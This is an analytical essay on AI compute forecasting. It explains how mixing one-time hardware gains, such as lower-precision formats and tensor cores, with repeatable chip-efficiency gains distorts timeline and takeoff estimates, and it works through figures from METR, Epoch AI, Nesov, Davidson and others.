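The newest timelines models mostly treat computing power as a single input. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 models, projects that growth in the leading developer's compute will slow as chip production, investment and energy run into limits. It leaves out the automation of hardware research.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, after which the growth rate falls steadily from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058. METR doesn't specify a number format or separate growth in chip efficiency from growth in spending. Even so, the 2058 rate implies a hardware slowdown. If spending on chips were growing by even 3% a year then, efficiency could grow by only about 21%, well below the recent rate.

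Other forecasters start from dollar figures. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the dollar value of OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing 2.2x a year. It argued that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing a model, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also starts from OpenAI's spending, including the company's own forecasts to 2030. A forecaster still has to assume a trend in price-performance to convert dollars into operations.

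*Slowdown After 2028* measures chips by their BF16 speed and forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* gives a more optimistic near-term forecast, arguing that existing trends, including those in hardware, can continue until 2030.

Forecasts that vary other assumptions may still use a single assumption about hardware. Epoch AI's projection of how many large AI models developers will train has conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. Investment differs between them, but price-performance is the same in all three, so the range doesn't reflect uncertainty about how long hardware gains will last.

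| Forecast | Hardware assumption | Number format | Separate format step | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2x every 2.5 years per dollar | not fixed | no, low precision is part of a 6x design gain | about 6 OOMs |
| Epoch AI, power to 2030 | 1.28x a year per watt | 16-bit starting point | 2x for FP8 | no step beyond FP8 |
| Epoch AI, chips to 2030 | 1.44x a year per chip | 16-bit and FP8 | none | none on efficiency |
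| Dean | 1.35x a year per unit of area | FP16, with stocks in TPP | none | none before 2028 |
| METR | total compute 2.6x a year to 2029 | none | none | growth slows to 1.25x by 2058 |
| Epoch AI, lead times | dollars of hardware, 2.2x a year | none | none | longer lead times |

### Extending a mixed-format trend

The most damaging error is to extend a trend that mixes number formats, and none of the forecasts in the table clearly does this. Huang's law comes closest, because it compares a 16-bit speed with a sparse 4-bit one and Dally expects it to continue.

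Bergal (2019), which Epoch AI compares with its own analysis, found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16, and every 1.8 years in FP16 with fused multiply-adds, the operation that tensor cores perform. If these trends continued for ten years, the gains would be 4.8x, 10x and 47x. Epoch AI suspects that the fastest trend is unreliable because it rests on only nine data points. In Epoch AI's larger dataset, FP16 speed per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, about the same as FP32.

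### Counting low precision twice

A forecast can count the gain from low precision twice, because that gain depends on both chips and training methods. Davidson's model and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, both use effective compute. In Epoch AI's description of GATE, AI improves only through more physical computation and better algorithms. Anyone using such a model has to decide whether to count the gain from low precision as more physical computation or as better algorithms.

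Forecasters go wrong most easily when they estimate algorithmic progress from prices. Suppose the price of reaching a certain test score falls tenfold in a year. Chips contribute 1.3x in a fixed format, a switch from 8 bits to 4 contributes 2x, and better algorithms contribute the remaining 3.85x. A forecaster who divides the tenfold fall by 1.3 will attribute 7.7x to algorithms. Multiplying this by a hardware gain of 2.6x, which also includes the format switch, gives 20x, twice the true figure.

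*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes care to avoid this. It cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls 9x to 900x a year, but notes that the declines also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. Adjusted for hardware, the rate of algorithmic progress is close to the rate in pretraining. Measuring algorithms by the number of operations they need also avoids the problem, since switching from FP8 to FP4 doesn't reduce that number.

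None of the forecasts in the table clearly counts low precision twice. METR's model might, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 5x a year in both training and inference, and the compute series doesn't specify a number format. The effect would be modest. If the 5x included a doubling from a switch to a lower-precision format, spread over four years, the rest of algorithmic progress would be 4.2x a year.

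### Leaving out a format gain still to come

Epoch AI's power estimate is a clear example of this error, though a deliberate one. Since 2024, NVIDIA has trained a model with 550 billion parameters in 4-bit arithmetic. If moving from FP8 to FP4 improves energy efficiency by 1.6x to 2x, the 2030 training run would need 3 to 4 gigawatts instead of 6. The saving could be much smaller, because rounding errors may matter more in very large runs.

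Dean checks the trend in FP16 and adds nothing for narrower formats, so the forecast has the same gap. A BF16 count like the one in *Slowdown After 2028* also stays the same when a developer switches from BF16 to FP8, even if the same chips finish the job in little more than half the time.

A fixed-format trend is still the better starting point, because a forecaster can add a missing step afterwards but can't easily remove past steps from a mixed trend without going back to the data on individual chips.

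### A forecasting procedure

Forecasters can avoid these errors in four steps, which together put numbers on the repeatable rate g and the capped one-time terms in the formula for H(t).

1. **Choose a measure and a reference format**, such as BF16 operations per dollar without sparsity. Convert all chips to that format, and measure algorithmic progress in operations rather than dollars.
2. **Fit the growth rate within that format.** Remove past jumps, such as the arrival of tensor cores, before fitting.
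3. **Add each remaining one-time gain as a capped step.** Give it a maximum size, a range of dates and a discount for any loss of quality.
4. **Allow for sources that nobody has identified yet**, and state the allowance as a range.

The second step can matter most. Over ten years, the 62% annual trend that includes the arrival of tensor cores gives a gain of about 125x, while Epoch AI's 36% annual rate for ordinary circuits gives about 22x, so leaving in that one jump could inflate the forecast almost sixfold. The lower rate may be a little too low, so it makes sense to try both rates and to look at the chips released since the jump.

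Forecasters also need to choose the measure carefully, because the same chips improve at different rates on different measures. In Dean's forecast, the cost of owning one H100-equivalent falls from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, while the power it needs falls from 1.3 kilowatts to 550 watts. Performance therefore improves by 35% a year per dollar but only 24% a year per watt.

### A ten-year example

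Suppose repeatable gains add 30% a year, and designers have halved the number of bits every four years, doubling speed each time. Total speed has then grown 55% a year. Extending that trend for ten years gives

1.3^10 × 2^(10/4) = 13.8 × 5.7 = 78x

This forecast assumes two and a half more halvings. If only one is left, the gain is

1.3^10 × 2 = 28x

and the naive forecast is 2.8 times too high. The error depends on how many halvings remain, which in turn depends on what one is forecasting. The discounted figures below use the net gains calculated earlier for a small model in NVFP4, which are 1.6x for moving from FP8 to FP4 and 3.0x for moving from BF16 to FP4.

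| Halvings left | Example | Gain at full value | Gain with quality discount | Naive forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | peak speed of a chip that already has FP4, if nothing narrower follows | 14x | 14x | 5.7x |
| One | training that moves from FP8 to FP4 | 28x | 22x | 2.8x to 3.5x |
| Two | training that moves from BF16 to FP4 | 55x | 41x | 1.4x to 1.9x |

Two forecasters looking at the same chips can therefore get different answers without either being wrong. A forecast of the peak speed of NVIDIA's chips should probably use the first row, because the company has already moved to FP4. If the forecast is for training at a company that still uses BF16, it can include two more halvings, although only part of a training job will speed up.

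The error also takes time to appear. With one halving left, the naive and corrected forecasts agree through year four, when both reach 5.7x. The naive forecast is 1.4 times too high by year six and 2.8 times too high by year ten. Leaving out a ceiling therefore makes little difference to a forecast that ends in 2027 or 2030, but it can make a forecast that runs to 2050 badly wrong.

The date range in the third step affects the timing of the gain more than its final size. If the last halving takes eight years to spread instead of four, the gain after four years is 4.0x instead of 5.7x, but the gain after ten years is still 28x.

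An error in the repeatable rate can distort a forecast just as much. Growth of 40% a year instead of 30% would double the ten-year gain, as would one extra halving.

### Allowing for unknown gains

Stopping at 28x would leave out new one-time gains, which is the same mistake as removing one-time gains from Moore's law without replacing them. The model of randomly arriving gains gives a simple way to add an allowance for them. Suppose a new one-time gain of 2x arrives on average once every ten years. With one format halving left at full value, the possible outcomes after ten years are as follows.

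| New gains in ten years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 28x |
| One | 37% | 55x |
| Two or more | 26% | 110x or more |

The median is now 55x, with a 26% chance of exceeding the naive forecast. A few very large outcomes raise the mean to 75x, almost equal to the naive forecast. A forecaster who reports only the mean could conclude that the correction made no difference, so it is better to give the median and the range.

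The same allowance raises the median to 28x with no halvings left and to 110x with two. With two left, the naive forecast is too low because it counts two and a half doublings from one-time gains, while the corrected forecast counts three. With one halving left, new sources would have to add 11% a year to bring the median back to 78x.

One new 2x gain per decade is a guess, and past data can't establish the rate, but there are some candidates for the next one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that future AI systems might replace floating-point arithmetic with a new data format on purpose-built chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points to new computing paradigms and memory designs, and argues that peak FLOP/s is becoming a poor guide to how much computation AI systems can use. Some future gains may therefore not appear in the reference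 measure, and forecasters would have to estimate them from the speed of real jobs.

Cheaper chips are another candidate, and they become more likely if technical progress slows. Cotra's 8x over 20 years is equivalent to 2.8x over ten, which would be exactly enough to close the gap if one halving is left. But NVIDIA's launch prices have kept rising so far. Cheaper chips would also improve only performance per dollar, so they would not help a data centre that is short of electricity.

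## How much does the distinction change AI timelines and takeoff speed?

Mistaking a one-time hardware gain for a repeatable one shifts forecasts of AI timelines by only weeks or months while spending on chips is growing fast. If spending stops growing, the same mistake can shift them by years or decades.

Vladimir Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* lets us calculate both effects because it measures the largest training systems in one number format, BF16.

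| Year | Largest training system | Speed in FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, projected | not given | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |

The speed of these systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55x a year. Nesov estimates that performance per dollar grows 1.4x a year. On a log scale, better and cheaper chips therefore account for 27% of the growth in speed, and higher spending for the other 73%.

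The 1.4x figure comes from Epoch AI's historical trend and from a check on recent chips. The cost of 10^15 FLOP/s, including buildings, power and networking, was about $45,000 with H100s and about $22,000 with Blackwell chips two years later. Both prices are for BF16 on tensor cores, so the improvement doesn't come from narrower formats or the introduction of tensor cores. However, this check covers only one change of chip generation.

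If performance per dollar grew only 1.2x a year from 2026 while spending kept rising as before, developers would reach the speed projected for 2028 about three months late. At 1.3x a year, they would be about six weeks late.

### When spending stops growing

At the recent pace, the largest training system would cost about $770 billion by 2030. Nesov thinks companies probably can't pay this unless AI becomes much more capable first, and considers what happens if budgets stop growing at the $140 billion projected for 2028. Computing power would then grow 1.4x a year instead of 3.55x. It would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050.

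If g is the annual growth factor, the wait is ln 2,000 / ln g years, which is very sensitive to g.

| Growth in performance per dollar | Years to repeat the 2,000x | Reached around |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x a year | 22.6 | 2050 |
| 1.3x a year | 29.0 | 2057 |
| 1.2x a year | 41.7 | 2070 |

Mixing one-time and repeatable gains can move a forecast from 2057 to 2050. Speed per dollar grew 41% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which include the arrival of tensor cores, but 30% a year on Epoch AI's measure of ordinary circuits. A forecaster who extends the 41% trend assumes more jumps like tensor cores. However, the step from the H100 to Blackwell supports the higher rate even without such a jump, so growth of about 41% a year remains possible.

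Future one-time gains also save time, and they save more when growth is slow. If computing power grows by a factor of g each year, a one-time gain of a factor of M brings a given level forward by ln M / ln g years. A doubling saves about six and a half months when growth is 3.55x a year, two years at 1.4x and nearly four years at 1.2x. Nesov treats profit margins this way. Eliminating them would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which saves 2.8 of the 22 years.

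A commenter on the essay suggested counting chips instead of dollars. Training compute is then efficiency per unit of chip area, times the area produced, times the share of all chips used in one training run. The commenter expected these to grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year in the near term, or 3.3x combined, which is close to Nesov's figure. Like chip efficiency, the other two factors include one-time gains, since production for AI has grown partly by taking up spare capacity at TSMC, and the share of chips in one run cannot pass 100%.

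After the slowdown, the commenter expected gains of 1.3x a year from production and 1.2x from efficiency. Together that is 1.56x a year, so the second 2,000x would take 17 years. But on a fixed budget, buying 1.3 times as much chip area each year requires the price per unit of area to fall 23% a year. Nesov doesn't expect that to happen, because wafers are becoming harder to make. The 1.56x rate therefore depends mostly on budgets continuing to grow.

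They may well do so for a while. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. A $140 billion system now looks easier to finance, but a $770 billion system would still cost more than seven years of revenue at that rate.

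### Algorithms soften the slowdown

These waits are for physical computing power, but effective compute also depends on algorithms. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, as they have recently, effective compute will have grown about 1.5-million-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that growth on a fixed budget would take 9.9 years if hardware improves 1.4x a year and 11.1 years if it improves 1.2x. The slower hardware rate therefore adds just over one year to the wait for effective compute, compared with 19 years for physical computing power.

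Algorithms may not keep up that pace, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Another commenter on Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that a freeze on computing power and hiring would halve the rate of algorithmic progress in two or three years. If algorithms improved only 1.5x a year, the same growth in effective compute would take 19 years at 1.4x and 24 years at 1.2x. The commenter also expected a sharp slowdown in computing power by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

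The second 2,000x may also achieve less than the first, because natural text is running out. Nesov estimates that a model trained on the 2028 system could need up to 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including a lot of low-quality text.

### Returns to hardware research

A forecast of 1.3x or 1.4x a year assumes that chipmakers keep increasing their research, and chip sales pay for much of it. Economists often describe the link between research and progress with a single number, the returns to research, r. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency doubles r times. In terms of growth rates,

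growth in efficiency = r × growth in cumulative research

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r by dividing past growth in FLOP per dollar by growth in the semiconductor industry's cumulative inflation-adjusted research spending. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 28% means an increase of 32% a year.

| Period | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in FLOP per dollar | r |
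|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses 5.2 as the central estimate.

In this model, efficiency gains slow if chip sales level off and research spending stops growing with them. After a long period in which spending grows 5% a year, cumulative research equals about 20 years of spending at the current rate, so one more year at that rate adds 5%. Twenty years later, the total has doubled and a year's spending adds only 2.5%. With r at 5.2, efficiency gains fall over those 20 years from about 30% a year to 14%, and the second 2,000x takes about 66 years, compared with 29 if spending kept growing 5% a year.

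One-time gains in the historical record inflate the estimate of r. If they supplied 40% of past growth on a log scale, repeatable gains supplied the other 60%. For the same research effort, r for repeatable gains alone is then 40% lower, or 3.1 instead of 5.2.

Leaving out the research that went into the one-time gains, as well as the gains themselves, usually doesn't change the estimate. If that research was a constant share of the total, the rest grew at the same 5.4% a year, and r is still 3.1. The estimate falls by less than 40% only if research on repeatable gains grew more slowly than research as a whole. If it grew at 4% a year, for example, r would be 4.2.

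Davidson's estimate of 5.2 mostly avoids the problem because its growth rate of 28% matches Epoch AI's trend for FP32 speed per dollar, which excludes narrower formats and tensor cores. Using Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit trend instead would give about 6.4, or 7.5 with sparsity included. Epoch AI's newer trend for ordinary circuits gives 4.9. All of these estimates divide the growth rate by the same 5.4%, although the periods differ slightly. Including tensor cores and sparsity can therefore raise the estimate by about half, from 4.9 to 7.5.

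Transistor counts provide a check, because switching to narrower number formats doesn't add transistors to a chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research effort behind Moore's law. They divided combined research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers, and found that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They treated growth in transistor counts as a steady 35% a year, so each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971.

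That apparently very low return is consistent with a high r. Effort grew about 6.8% a year, and dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort produced about five doublings in transistor count. Research productivity fell because each doubling of transistor count needed more work than the last.

The estimate of r depends heavily on whose research is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure used by Bloom and colleagues rose 8-fold, which implies an r of 7.3. Intel's research rose 347-fold, which implies an r of 2.6. According to Davidson, NVIDIA's research spending grew 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If that were the right measure of the effort behind better GPUs, r would be 2. Uncertainty about research effort therefore affects r at least as much as the correction for one-time gains does.

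### From returns to takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Davidson measures it mainly as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training the second takes about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training the first, though anything from one to eight would not be surprising.

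In a simple calculation that leaves out any help from AI, Davidson uses Cotra's growth rates of 28% a year each for spending, hardware and algorithms. These add up to 84% a year, so an increase of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years. If hardware growth is 40% lower, the total is 73% and the increase takes nearly 13 years. Once spending grows only 3% a year, the same reduction in hardware growth lengthens the time from about 16 years to 19.

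AI would speed up the crossing by doing research itself. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops:

- **Software:** AI develops better training methods, data and ways of using models.
- **Chip technology:** AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more chips and factories.

The distinction between one-time and repeatable hardware gains matters mainly for chip technology. Forethought estimates that the chip technology feedback loop could yield about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement with present-day transistors and 6 in total, compared with 12 for software. Chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude before it reaches the limits of solar energy on Earth. Halving the bit width once more would add at most 0.3 orders of magnitude, so the remaining gains from number formats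 hardly affect how far AI could eventually progress.

Repeatable gains matter more for takeoff speed. According to Davidson, each doubling in efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers doubles whenever efficiency does, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

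| Loop | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, Davidson's estimate | 5.2 | 57% |
| Chip technology, 40% lower | 3.1 | 62% |
| Software, Davidson's estimate | 1.25 | 87% |
| No acceleration | 1 | 100% |

The 40% correction makes the first doubling take 1.7 times as long but hardly changes the acceleration after that, because r is still 3.1, well above 1. The software estimate of r is much closer to 1, and Davidson considers its data much weaker. If its true value were 0.8, software progress alone would slow down, and AI would need better chips to keep accelerating. When both loops run together, their returns add up to 3.9, which is still far above 1.

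This calculation assumes that r stays constant and that new chips replace old ones immediately. Davidson's full model lowers r towards zero as chips approach physical limits. Replacing chips also takes years.

### A burst from the remaining one-time gains

AI researchers could use up the remaining one-time gains quickly. Suppose these gains total 4x and human engineers would take ten years to get them, adding about 15% a year. If AI did the same work ten times as fast, the full 4x would arrive in one year. If repeatable gains added another 30% a year, efficiency would rise 5.2-fold in that year but only 1.3-fold in the next. A forecaster who estimated r from the first year would expect an acceleration that could not continue once the one-time gains ran out.

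The gains that actually remain could provide a burst of about this size. Moving training from FP8 to FP4 would give about 1.6x, by the earlier estimate for a small model, and raising utilisation from 20% to 70% would give 3.5x. Together that is 5.6x, or three-quarters of an order of magnitude. This is probably too high, because faster arithmetic makes high utilisation harder to reach and large models may lose more from FP4.

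Even so, a 5.6x gain equals about two years of progress at Davidson's 84% a year and could shorten an 11-year takeoff to about 9 years. Both changes consist mostly of software for chips that already support FP4, so AI could make them without waiting for a factory. Another specialised circuit would need a full cycle of design and manufacturing.

### Design and manufacturing delays

Hardware cycles take years. NVIDIA has recently released a new chip generation about every two years, and TSMC plans about three years between its N2 and A14 processes. Davidson found estimates that building a chip factory takes two to five years.

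The chip-technology loop would soon run into these delays. With r at 5.2, the first doubling takes about 2.5 years at the historical rate, the second 1.4 and the third 0.8, which is much shorter than a chip generation. With r at 3.1, the first three doublings take 4.1, 2.6 and 1.6 years. Delays slow the faster path more, so they reduce the practical difference between the two estimates.

Faster growth in research spending would also take years to have its full effect, because progress depends on cumulative research, which includes decades of past work. Davidson guesses that once governments and companies recognise the potential of advanced AI, spending on hardware research could grow 17% a year instead of 4%. FLOP per dollar would eventually double about every nine months. But growth in cumulative research would start at 4% and reach only 7% after five years and 11% after ten. With r at 5.2,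 efficiency would be growing at continuous rates of 37% and 55% at those points, compared with 88% in the long run.

A sudden jump in effort would shorten this lag, and Davidson worries that the full model is too conservative because it leaves out such jumps. If AI raised annual research tenfold overnight, cumulative research would grow 40% in the first year instead of 4%, and double in two and a half years. Growth would then slow to 20% a year unless the number of AI researchers kept rising. Hardware could improve enormously if factories could build the new designs quickly enough.

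Production responds more slowly than research. Davidson puts its growth during an all-out effort at about 22% a year and would be surprised by anything above 40%. He bases this guess on TSMC's revenue, which grew 14% to 29% a year, and on munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew 20% to 45%. Chip factories are harder to expand than munitions plants because they need scarce equipment and specialised workers.

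### A takeoff that needs few new chips

The distinction matters less if software alone can drive a takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this scenario. AI systems use a fixed stock of chips more and more efficiently to do AI research, and this loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fades. Ten years of progress might then take six months. This would require neither new chips nor one-time gains in chip design.

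Forethought's estimate of 12 orders of magnitude suggests that there is enough room. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 FLOP, which is 5 orders of magnitude more. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The gap of 5 may be too high. By Nesov's figures, the largest training system of 2026 can provide about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would reduce the gap to 3.6. That still leaves far more room than current chip technology does.

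Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that automated AI research could compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. Patel and Jerry Han compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text. Researchers can work on both without new chips, but they still need chips to test what they produce, so a fixed stock could slow them down.

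Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies high confidence, and gives a software-driven explosion a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, puts the chance above 50% and thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

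Recent experience favours the shorter estimates. Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

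Faster chips can explain little of this surprise, because even NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, has stayed close to the old hardware trend. Todd's explanation is that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends. The faster trend continued. Forecasters show similar caution when they discount a hardware gain as one-time.

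Even the more sceptical forecasts now have fairly short timelines. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both helped run Epoch AI, began under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

The hardware trend can't settle the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo about the next three years, because over that period growth of 1.4x a year gives only 1.6 times as much performance per dollar as growth of 1.2x. By 2040 the difference is almost ninefold, so a forecast with Erdil's median should account for the trend. With fixed budgets, the slower hardware trend would delay the effective compute otherwise expected in 2040 by about 1.7 years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and by nearly 12 years if they stopped improving.
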